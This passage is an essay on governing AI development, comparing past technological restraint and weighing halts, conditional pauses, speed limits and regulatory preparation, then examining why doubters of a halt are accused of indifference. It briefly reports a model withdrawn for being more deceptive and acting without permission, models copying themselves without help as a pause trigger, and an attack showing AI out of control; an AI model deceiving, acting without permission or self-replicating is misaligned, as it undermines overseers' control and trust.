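Aidinoff and Kaiser compare recombinant DNA, nuclear research and the polygraph, or lie detector, to find what they have in common, without claiming that any past technology closely matches AI. Their main conclusion is that experts' voluntary restraint has rarely, if ever, been enough, especially once a technology leaves the laboratory. American courts, for example, largely kept polygraph evidence out of trials, but this did not restrict the device's use elsewhere. A 1983 report to Congress estimated that employers and others outside the federal government used it more than a million times a year.

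The two historians want continuing democratic oversight of AI, which is compatible with either managing or halting it. The three cases they chose can show that such oversight is possible, but not how often it succeeds or whether a public that can inspect a city laboratory could also inspect a company's unreleased model.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024, where the research organisation RAND used history to help people think more imaginatively. The 12 participants, who included business leaders and two former members of Congress, received descriptions of a world in 2045 in which AI had helped people flourish, and had to work out how society might have got there. Over lunch, historians told them about machines that displaced workers, investment booms and the monopolies of the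 late 19th century. The participants then revised their accounts.

In the morning the groups mostly criticised the scenarios, and in the afternoon they discussed how institutions might change. The organisers think the historical cases helped, but they did not test this. The groups may have taken a broader view in the afternoon simply because they had spent the morning getting to know the problem. Lempert and colleagues suggest that future workshops give the history to some groups and not to others. Even that test would not settle whether a halt can work, because none of the cases was about stopping a technology and the workshop deliberately left out catastrophic risks.

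AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked more directly for restraint. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

- *Geoengineering*, or deliberately cooling the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
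- *Nuclear power* has faced bans in some countries and expensive safety rules in others. In the United States, the rules raised construction costs about tenfold.
- *Human challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards have long been reluctant to allow them.

In each case, social norms and regulation deterred people from pursuing something valuable. One mechanism is that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Another is that restricting a technology's use slows its improvement. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper with experience until about 1970, when opposition and regulation reduced the number being built, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely.

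Norms can also collapse suddenly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. If a halt to AI research relied on scientists' disapproval, a few respected people could end it without a vote or a treaty.

AI Impacts' largest doubt about its own evidence is whether those who held back would have profited much themselves. Society might have gained trillions from faster vaccines, but a vaccine maker could not have collected most of that money, so it may not have been very tempted. AI companies expect to collect much more of the value they create, so they would have to resist a stronger incentive than most of those in the three cases.

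### Which cases people choose

A list of successful restraints does not show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that the group brainstorms, asks other people and searches the literature for cases in which somebody declined to pursue a valuable technology. That method is bound to find restraint. The five cases in the table have a similar bias, because they are famous and governments documented them well. Attempts that collapsed early are less likely to appear in either list.

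The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because nobody remembers a technology that people abandoned before it had a name. Some of the most complete successes of restraint may therefore be missing. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many cases that the group has not investigated, including CFCs, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some of these may have failed because they were impractical, which would make them poor evidence about restraint. Matthijs Maas, who studies how to govern AI, has collected a similar list and scored each case for the strength of the restraint and its relevance to advanced AI. He describes the scores as subjective.

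To find out whether technologies jump ahead after a pause, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched one database of 135 entries on cost and production and another of 21 case studies. It looked for pauses with an outside cause, since a technology that stalls because the engineering is hard tells us little about the effects of a ban. Choosing the data before knowing what they contain reduces the temptation to pick convenient examples, but it doesn't remove every bias. The 21 case studies came from a project on sudden progress, so they may not be typical of technology as a whole.

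### What would have happened otherwise

To judge a halt, people need to know what would have happened without it. They can estimate this best for CFCs, because chemists understand how the gases destroy ozone. In a simulation NASA scientists published in 2009, continued growth in CFC production destroyed two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. Economists used hourly records of which power stations ran to estimate the pollution caused by Germany's nuclear plant closures. That estimate is fairly solid, but nobody can observe the accidents the closures may have prevented.

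The pause on recombinant DNA research is harder to assess. No disaster followed, but that could be because the precautions worked or because the experiments were safe all along. Later experience favours the second explanation, since laboratories relaxed their precautions without the feared accidents. The pause may still have been reasonable, because nobody had that experience in 1974 and the delay did little harm.

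According to Air & Space Magazine's *Why We Don’t Have an SST*, NASA ended another supersonic programme in 1998 after Boeing concluded that such an aircraft would have to be as quiet and economical as the best ordinary airliner, which was impossible at the time. This suggests that the ban on supersonic flight across America was only one obstacle to supersonic airliners, although opponents of bans sometimes treat their absence as a loss that regulation caused. Opponents can reply that without the ban, airlines would have bought more of the aircraft and manufacturers would have learned to make them quieter and cheaper, which may be true, but nobody can check it.

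### Military value, speed and a single failure

None of the five halts required a country to give up a major weapon. The American ban on supersonic flight applies only to civil aircraft, and air forces have kept flying faster than sound. Restraint has worked less well for technologies with high military value. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to stop his colleagues from publishing research on nuclear fission. Some journals held papers back, but the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that papers had suddenly stopped appearing, took this as confirmation that a nuclear weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. American secrecy after the war did not prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb within a few years.

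AI has obvious military uses, so this record weakens the comparison between an AI treaty and the Montreal Protocol. A government that stopped using CFCs did not have to worry that a rival would use them to defeat it. This difference matters less for rules within one country, or for an agreement between leaders who both think nobody could control a superintelligence.

AI is also developing faster than any of the five technologies did, and a new generation of models can arrive before officials finish writing rules for the last one. Governments took 13 years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on a treaty, and another nine to end production in rich countries. According to Brookings, the spindle of the first Industrial Revolution took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, which gave lawmakers time to adapt.

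People who think a halt is impractical can use this fact to argue that a treaty would come too late. Those who favour a halt can answer that rules for managing AI would also come too late, and that Berg's group and the White House both stopped the work first and wrote the rules afterwards. These examples are persuasive evidence that a halt can come before the rules, but those halts applied to a small number of laboratories that depended on public money and professional approval.

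The most serious difference may be that a halt on AI could tolerate less cheating. AI Impacts observes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so that two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. The ozone layer could survive several years of illegal production in China because everyone else had stopped. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a halt that was 99 per cent effective might still fail. Cheating may also be harder to detect, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is easy to recognise. Even so, an imperfect halt could be worth having if it delayed the first dangerous system and researchers used the time well.

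## Policies that keep both stopping and continuing possible

A government that halts AI development too early may lose its benefits for years, but if it waits too long, it may no longer be able to stop development. Several proposals would postpone the choice until people know more while trying to keep both options open, although a government can lose an option just by waiting. Collingridge gave similar advice about technology in general, recommending decisions that are easy to correct.

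### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate it well later. They make four assumptions:

- Developers may build *transformative AI*, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm or good will come of them, or how best to govern them.
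- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such military importance to some degree.
- Building the institutions to do this takes years, so governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

Winter and Bullock want developers to report on their models to the government, publish less sensitive information and accept outside audits. They would protect employees who warn officials of a danger, help companies secure their model weights, and set government pay high enough to recruit people who might otherwise work for AI companies. They would also expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, which gets about a tenth as much money as its British equivalent.

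Companies would bear little of the cost. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. Taxpayers would pay most of the rest, and Winter and Bullock would accept almost any amount because they think the stakes justify even a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of helping. Their argument is less convincing for things that money cannot quickly buy, such as expertise in testing frontier models. Few people have it, and a government that assigns them to one task cannot use them for another.

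The rules should also be easy to update. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, uses the same $100 million threshold.

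Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on policies that "preserve optionality" because little else seemed possible, but that these policies were not enough. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough once serious dangers appear. The Hugging Face attack, three months after their essay, is a reason to ask whether preparation is still enough.

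### The case for passing no bills yet

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, uses similar reasoning against AI legislation. In finance, a *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that puts off building a factory can still build it once it knows how many customers it will have. Rinehart argues that regulators hold such an option, and that an early law uses it up before they know what needs regulating.

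He thinks they can wait because they already have more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products. On existential risks, he writes that "detection is more important than prevention".

Rinehart's argument depends on bad laws being hard to undo, and Winter and Bullock agree that they usually are. They disagree with him about whether governments can wait and still be able to act. An investor's option on a share lasts for a period set by contract, but a government that could control AI in 2025 has no guarantee that it will be able to in 2030. Detecting a danger is useful only if somebody can then act on it. Rinehart assumes that regulators can hold their authority in reserve, while Winter and Bullock think governments have yet to build much of it.

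### Whether the power to intervene lasts

In the worked example, the better choice depends on *s*, the chance that the government can still withdraw the technology when harm appears. The technology has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 400, or only 50 if the government withdraws it in time. Going ahead is worth 50 + 35*s*. If halting first is certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful, halting is worth 81, and going ahead is better only when *s* is above 31/35, or about 89 per cent. If a halt has only an even chance of revealing this, it is worth 63, and going ahead is better when *s* is above about 37 per cent.

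The formula also gives the value of preparation. If expert staff, good tests and clear laws raised *s* from 40 to 90 per cent, going ahead would be worth 81.5 instead of 64, so the government should be willing to pay up to 17.5 for the improvement.

The US government still has the power to withdraw a model that runs on a company's own servers, as its June order against Claude Fable 5 showed. Congress did not need to pass an AI law first, which supports Rinehart's view that old powers can be useful.

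But the order had a weak legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that officials cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, then applied it to nearly all foreigners. Export rules cover the release of technology, such as source code, but someone who gets an answer from a model has arguably not received the technology behind it. The rules also give officials no obvious way to stop a company from training a model in an American data centre.

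Other government powers are weakening as developers publish more weights and learn to train models with fewer chips. Rinehart's case is therefore strongest for harms from models that run on company servers, such as bad medical advice, and weakest for training and open weights, where a government that waits for clear evidence may no longer be able to act on it.

Laws have not clearly become harder to pass. AI companies have more money for lobbying than they did when Rinehart wrote, but the public is also worried, and members of Congress have introduced three bills that would let the government stop some AI systems.

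Congress could also deliberately take away states' power to regulate AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would probably not have repealed the ban or replaced the state rules with federal ones. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that the original FRONTIER Act also banned state action, this time permanently, while creating a new federal shutdown power. If the federal official in charge chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could. Trahan's plan to let states keep stricter laws would correct this.

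### Conditional pauses

A *conditional pause* begins when a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of some ability, and ends when the developer supplies evidence that it is safe to continue. For example, a company might have to stop training stronger models once its current model can copy itself to other computers without help. Researchers would have better models to study than if the pause began today, and companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. People might also accept a longer pause once they had seen a danger.

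A conditional pause fails if the test misses the danger or somebody ignores the result. In the worked example, which leaves aside false alarms and assumes that a pause always prevents the damage when it works, the pause would need to work at least 78 per cent of the time to be better than halting first. If the test caught the danger 85 per cent of the time and the company paused in 85 per cent of those cases, the policy would work only 72 per cent of the time.

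Anthropic published the first commitment of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

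Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended such commitments as early drafts. He argued that researchers might need decades to understand AI risks thoroughly, so companies should try rough rules now and keep improving them. This approach is sensible if a company revises a test because it has found a better one, but the freedom to revise rules also allows a company to drop one when it becomes inconvenient.

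In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to being bound in advance. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy did bind the company in advance.

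OpenAI's record is mixed. Since 2025, its safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as Rodriguez notes. It paused training in August 2026 after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). The Hugging Face attack also influenced that decision, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold mattered.

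At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It released Astra despite testers' doubts about the model's safety, but less than a month later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Both companies have therefore held back to their own disadvantage, but each still decides for itself whether a bad result is a reason to stop.

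OpenAI now proposes thresholds for the whole industry, which would weaken a lab's excuse that its competitors are not stopping. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would be how well people can monitor a model. The company has not said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

Rules of this kind also have to specify what happens when a test gives no clear answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework under which CAISI would test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore let untested models through. If the law instead made developers wait for the result, the same shortage of staff would cause a pause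 nobody had chosen. Spending on expertise, which Winter and Bullock recommend, reduces both risks.

### Evaluators and speed limits

Each of these policies keeps some choices open at the expense of others:

| Policy | Choice it keeps open | Choice it may let lapse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI laws for now | Writing better-informed laws later | Recalling models whose weights become public in the meantime | Little now, but perhaps hasty rules later |
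| Radical optionality | Strict regulation or none | Halting before developers build the next models | Public money and scarce experts |
| A company's own conditional pause | Continuing until a test shows danger, then stopping | Stopping in time, if the company waives the rule | Losing ground to competitors |
| A conditional pause in law | The same, without the company's consent | Continuing while the evidence of safety is unclear | A testing agency, and delays from false alarms |
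| Banning state laws before passing federal ones | A single national rule | Action by states if Congress does nothing | Little money, but only Congress can undo it |
| Embedded evaluators | Learning early that a company is breaking its rules | None directly | Staff, and the risk of leaking trade secrets |
| Speed limits | Stopping before the next large jump in capability | Staying ahead of rivals who do not slow down | Later benefits |

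Embedded evaluators would show whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, which is useful whether a government later halts development or lets it continue. But evaluators can't stop anything themselves, so their reports are of limited use unless a regulator or the company acts on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access close to an employee's. thezvi writes that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Since the access is voluntary, a company could also withdraw it if evaluators found something embarrassing.

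A speed limit gives people more time to notice a danger before the next model helps to build its successor. Anthropic's trial version bars a new frontier model from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei recommends longer waits, but Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers even those too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Koh and Sanguanmoo's model implies that the right speed limit may be zero if the evidence is bad enough.

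How much of its lead a company would lose under a speed limit depends on who else slows down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each 90-day wait delayed a company by the full 90 days, two to four waits would use up that lead. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. A speed limit also doesn't recall open models or restrict small training runs, though it may delay the new capabilities that open developers copy.

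### Whether to demand a halt early

Campaigners for a pause object that nobody can arrange one at the last minute. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and voters need time to get used to the idea. Some people who share their fears reply that society may get only one chance at a pause, and that pausing early could waste that chance on models too weak to teach researchers much.

The last three years give campaigners some support. The 2023 open letter failed without preventing later demands for a halt. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that an international treaty banning frontier AI development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. By September, Sanders and Casar had proposed their national ban. It is unlikely to pass while Trump can veto it, so Winter and Bullock may still be right. No government has imposed a pause, so nobody knows whether people would accept a second one if the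 first seemed pointless.

Campaigners could also start demanding a law that would halt training only when a model crossed a threshold. This would use the time before the danger arrives without stopping today's research. Many of them expect companies to argue their way out of the threshold, as Anthropic did with the one in its own policy. A law would be harder to change than a company policy, but companies can lobby to weaken it before it passes. Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October that would let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Officials might not be able to prove such harm until it was too late to act.

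Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more basic objection, also reported by Common Dreams. They argue that nobody can reliably tell which models are dangerous, so case-by-case rules would give companies a stamp of approval while they kept taking the same risks. If this is right, a conditional pause is safe only if inconclusive tests also trigger it, which would make it much like an immediate halt.

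### Whether governments use the powers they have

Opponents of regulation fear that officials will use a power to stop AI development even when it isn't needed. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Dario Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers that now look exaggerated. It warns against using each stronger model as an excuse for more government control.

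Events in 2026 partly support this. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute. The government usually reserves the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and this was reportedly its first public use against an American company. A judge later suspended the label (News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026)). According to S&P Global (2026), the official responsible for export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not need to. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6's release to a few trusted partners at the government's request (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)).

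These cases are good evidence that governments stretch their powers, but weaker evidence against giving them new ones. Congress did not write the export rules or the supply-chain label to deal with dangerous AI models. Officials used them because they had nothing more suitable, so refusing to pass an AI law did not protect Anthropic. A new law would protect companies only if it also limited the improvised use of old laws. Otherwise, officials could use whichever was more convenient.

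Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their recommendations because of the risk of abuse. They think reporting, testing and hiring make the public safer without giving officials much power to punish their enemies. But under these recommendations, a government could learn of a dangerous training run and have no clear legal power to stop it. A possible compromise is a narrow power with safeguards, such as the FRONTIER Act's suspensions, which a developer could contest at a hearing.

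## Why doubts about drastic policy are taken for indifference to risk

Someone can think AI is very dangerous and still prefer a narrow power over individual models to halting development. Supporters of a halt often suspect that these people do not really care about the danger. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, compares AI development to a speeding train with no brakes. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she asked the podcaster Liron Shapira why anyone would not "stop the train first". She does not trust people who are reluctant to stop it, whatever reasons they give.

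### What a refusal reveals

Someone can think AI gravely dangerous and still not support a halt, because supporting one also requires believing that it would work, that its drawbacks are bearable and that nothing better is available. People who leave out these other beliefs may infer, as Elmore's question suggests, that anyone who does not support a halt cannot think the danger grave. Three objections to a halt do not depend on AI being safe: Amodei doubts that rivals would stop, Hodak fears surveillance, and Bostrom often prefers a later pause.

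The extra beliefs can reduce support a lot even if each is popular. Suppose each of the three beliefs is accepted by 84 per cent of people who fear AI, and accepting one does not make a person more likely to accept another. Only 59 per cent (0.84 cubed) will accept all three.

An example with invented numbers shows how much we can learn about people's concern from their refusal to support a halt. In a group of 100 people, 70 care about the danger and 30 do not. A halt is supported by 60 per cent of those who care and 10 per cent of those who don't, perhaps because the latter dislike AI companies for other reasons.

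| | Support a halt | Do not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care about the danger | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Do not care | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 55 people who do not support a halt, 28 care about the danger, so anyone who accused all 55 of indifference would be wrong about half of them. Not supporting a halt is still some evidence of indifference, because it lowers the chance that a person cares from 70 to 51 per cent.

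Opposition to a drastic policy is weaker evidence of indifference to risk than opposition to a mild one, because drastic policies give people more reasons to object. Suppose 70 per cent of people care about the danger. If 95 per cent of them and half of everyone else would accept a mild law requiring companies to report serious incidents, only 19 per cent of those who rejected it would care about the danger.

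A person's other views are also evidence of whether they care about the danger. If 80 per cent of the non-supporters who care about it want compulsory outside tests of AI models, and 30 per cent of the other non-supporters do, then 73 per cent of the non-supporters who want such tests care about the danger. That is slightly more than the share in the population as a whole.

Some practical objections are excuses. A person who doesn't care about a danger may find it more respectable to call a policy unworkable than to admit indifference. One way to tell is to ask what would change their mind. Someone who opposes a halt only because China would cheat should support one that inspectors could verify. If they instead raise one new objection after another, suspicion is more reasonable, though they may simply have several.

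A person who has studied the evidence and puts the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent may still care a great deal about human survival. Campaigners who want to persuade that person need to discuss the evidence, because an appeal to conscience would not change the estimate.

People also make the inference in reverse, assuming that anyone who fears AI must want to stop it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that critics have for years used the 2023 open letter to mock people who warn about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause. He says most of them had not. In the example, this assumption would be wrong about 28 of the 70 people who care.

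### How people come to hide their doubts

Some people will keep their doubts to themselves if voicing them makes them look callous. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating, under social pressure, a view one does not hold. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) applies the idea to public scares about health and the environment. One of its main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where residents discovered in the 1970s that they lived beside buried chemical waste.

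Kuran and Sunstein think the danger was much smaller than people feared, and that some of those who publicly supported relocating the residents had private doubts. Officials and neighbours will hesitate to speak if people equate such doubts with cold-heartedness, and a request for more research with helping the polluters. Sceptics also have to explain themselves at length, while people who agree with the majority do not. Some sceptics may even attack others to protect their own reputations. An official who isn't yet under pressure may exaggerate a danger in case the public later decides that it was serious.

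Small differences between people can determine how far this spreads. Suppose ten researchers all privately doubt that a halt is wise. The first will endorse it in public after one other person does, the second after two people do, and so on up to the tenth. If a single campaigner endorses a halt, all ten researchers will follow. But if the third researcher waits for five endorsements instead of three, only the first two will follow. An outsider would see near-unanimous support in the first case and little in the second, although the researchers' private opinions were the same in both.

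Kuran and Sunstein call this a *reputational cascade*. In an *informational cascade*, by contrast, people sincerely adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. This can be sensible for someone without time to study the evidence, but a belief may spread widely when few of its holders have checked it, and it can collapse quickly when new information appears.

The two processes often work together, and both depend on the *availability heuristic*, the mental shortcut of judging a danger by how easily it comes to mind. In 1996 about 100 Americans died when cars hit deer, yet most Americans considered waste dumps far more dangerous than deer because waste dumps were often in the news. In an *availability cascade*, talk about a danger makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more talk. Meanwhile, people voice fewer doubts in public, and eventually they may stop having them.

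The Hugging Face attack gave people a vivid picture of AI out of control. Some harms of a halt are harder to imagine, such as a patient dying in 2035 because the halt delayed a medicine. But Kuran and Sunstein point out that the same kind of cascade can also make people ignore a serious danger. Researchers who expected colleagues to laugh at talk of human extinction had a reason to avoid the subject. Since a cascade can lead people to exaggerate a danger or to ignore it, we can't tell from the cascade alone whether the danger is real.

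### Why weighing costs can cause outrage

Supporters of a halt may also be offended that anyone weighs its drawbacks at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies *sacred values*, which a community treats as too important to trade for ordinary goods such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, the administrator could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on equipment and salaries.

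Participants' outrage averaged 5.41 on a seven-point scale when he chose the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. They were also angrier if he had deliberated for a long time, even when he saved Johnny, in which case their outrage rose from about 1.5 to 3.4. They evidently objected both to what he did with the money and to his considering it at all.

In another version, Robert had only one liver and had to choose between two dying boys. Here participants were less outraged when he found the decision hard and took his time (an average of 3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37). Tetlock and colleagues call the choice between money and a life a *taboo trade-off* and the choice between two lives a *tragic trade-off*.

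A halt to AI could look like a taboo trade-off or a tragic one. If opponents mention lost profits, they seem to be weighing money against human survival, and they may look worse the more carefully they calculate. If they mention patients who would die waiting for a treatment, they are comparing lives with lives. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as tragic or routine. Both sides therefore have a reason to choose their descriptions carefully, and listeners have a reason to ask what the money would have paid for.

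Different groups hold different things sacred. In an earlier experiment with student political activists, Tetlock and colleagues asked about buying and selling votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, and their outrage included judging anyone who would allow such deals as cruel or irrational. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by the deals, and directed most of their anger at people who would forbid them. By analogy, some opponents of a halt may treat the freedom to build technology as sacred, and be as unwilling to weigh it against other things as campaigners are to weigh extinction. Neither experiment was about AI, so this is a guess.

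### What happened with Covid

During the Covid pandemic, psychologists could study such reactions in a real emergency. In *Moralization of Covid-19 health response*, Graso, Chen and Reynolds (2020) tested whether people had *moralised* the fight against the virus, or come to treat it as a matter of right and wrong. If so, they would tolerate harm from Covid restrictions more readily than similar harm from other policies.

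The first study had 487 American participants, according to an article by the American Institute for Economic Research, which opposed lockdowns. Graso and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different versions of several stories and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. In one story, people online ridiculed and harassed a health expert called Dr Bloom. If he had questioned restrictions rather than called for more, participants found this treatment more acceptable, thought him less competent and felt more moral outrage towards him.

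The University of Illinois' *Efforts to combat COVID-19 perceived as morally right* describes another story, about a police officer who abused his powers either to enforce Covid restrictions or to stop speeding. In both versions, he detained the same number of people to prevent the same number of deaths. Participants were considerably more willing to punish him when he was stopping speeding.

The second study was in New Zealand, where the government was trying to eliminate the virus. Each of 180 participants read one of two research proposals. The first was to study whether continuing with elimination might cause more suffering than abandoning it, and the second was to study whether abandoning it might cause more. Both proposals contained the same information about their methods. According to Medical Xpress' *Study highlights 'moralisation' of COVID response and restrictions* (2020), participants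 who read the first proposal still rated its methods as less rigorous and its information as less accurate, and trusted its researchers less, than participants who read the second.

Some of these ratings may have been reasonable, since a person with good evidence that elimination was saving lives could fairly doubt a proposal suggesting the opposite. A lower rating for identical methods is harder to justify. The police story is stronger evidence of a double standard, because Graso and colleagues kept the numbers of detentions and deaths the same.

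Political opponents of restrictions moralised the issue too. Very conservative Americans felt less outrage than liberals at a scientist who argued against restrictions, but more at one who challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open. The University of Illinois quotes Chen as calling such a strong reversal very rare in psychology. Graso said her team took no position on whether moralising elimination was good or bad, or on how governments should handle Covid.

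Later writers found more examples of moral judgement. *Should governments moralize health?* describes a study of how people judged unvaccinated people suspected of infecting others. Vaccinated participants considered them less moral, trustworthy and empathetic than unvaccinated participants did. *The new normal* argues that extreme caution was defensible in early 2020, when little was known, but that governments should have reconsidered the costs as evidence came in. It suggests that fear-based messages fed an availability cascade. The book *Pandemic Power* goes further and accuses democratic governments of censoring critics, with the support of liberal intellectuals.

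The critics of lockdowns may have been wrong about the policy even if they were treated unfairly. In 2021, Science for the People's *The Politics of Scientific Consensus* reported that researchers still disagreed about which measures had done most to control the virus, because similar policies had produced very different results. It also cited the public health expert Devi Sridhar, who held that early and decisive action had limited deaths in South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand.

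Graso and colleagues measured how people react to dissent. Their results make it plausible that some critics of lockdowns kept quiet because they expected a hostile response, but the researchers did not measure how many did. Doing so would have required comparing what people said in public with what they believed in private.

### Accusations among people who fear AI

Many of the harshest accusations in the AI debate are between people who agree that AI could kill everyone. Elmore puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 per cent. She told Shapira that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety, and she called Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the company, a sell-out. She suspects that many employees who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company will win the race.

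The shares are a conflict of interest and a good reason to check what these employees claim about the safety of their products. But we can't tell from them what any particular employee believes. Someone may join Anthropic for the money, or because they think a careful company with a strong model reduces the risk. If they are wrong about that, they have misjudged how to reduce the risk, which is different from not caring about it. Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, also objected to Elmore's habit of psychoanalysing people.

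In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accused colleagues of hiding their support for a halt. They had met many people in AI safety, investment and politics who said privately that stopping would be best. In public, these people argued for milder policies because they thought a halt was impossible and feared they would lose influence by asking for one. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even if every sentence is literally true, because it leads the public to think that few experts want to stop. Each person who stays silent also makes it harder for others to speak.

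This preference falsification is the opposite of what happened at Love Canal, because here the pressure hides support for a drastic policy. By staying silent, these people may also help make a halt as impossible as they think it is.

One reader of the essay objected that a person can honestly campaign for a second-best policy. For example, someone who would prefer a $20 minimum wage may ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The reader is right, as long as the campaigner answers honestly when asked about $20. By the same standard, a researcher who privately wants a halt can back testing rules without deceiving anyone, but would be deceiving people by also calling a halt extreme. Leahy and Gabe do not always distinguish between supporting a weaker policy and misrepresenting one's views.

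Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had practical objections to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports that Ball called it counterproductive and argued that nobody could enforce a prohibition without a global organisation, which would have dangerous power. Ball also did not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove a system safe before building it. He said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had called for a permanent ban, and he prefers gradual, practical improvements.

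Supporters of the Statement answered these points. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, noted that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce. Another supporter pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating an all-powerful authority. Mowshowitz's main reply was that Ball offered no option between prohibition and building superintelligence as soon as possible.

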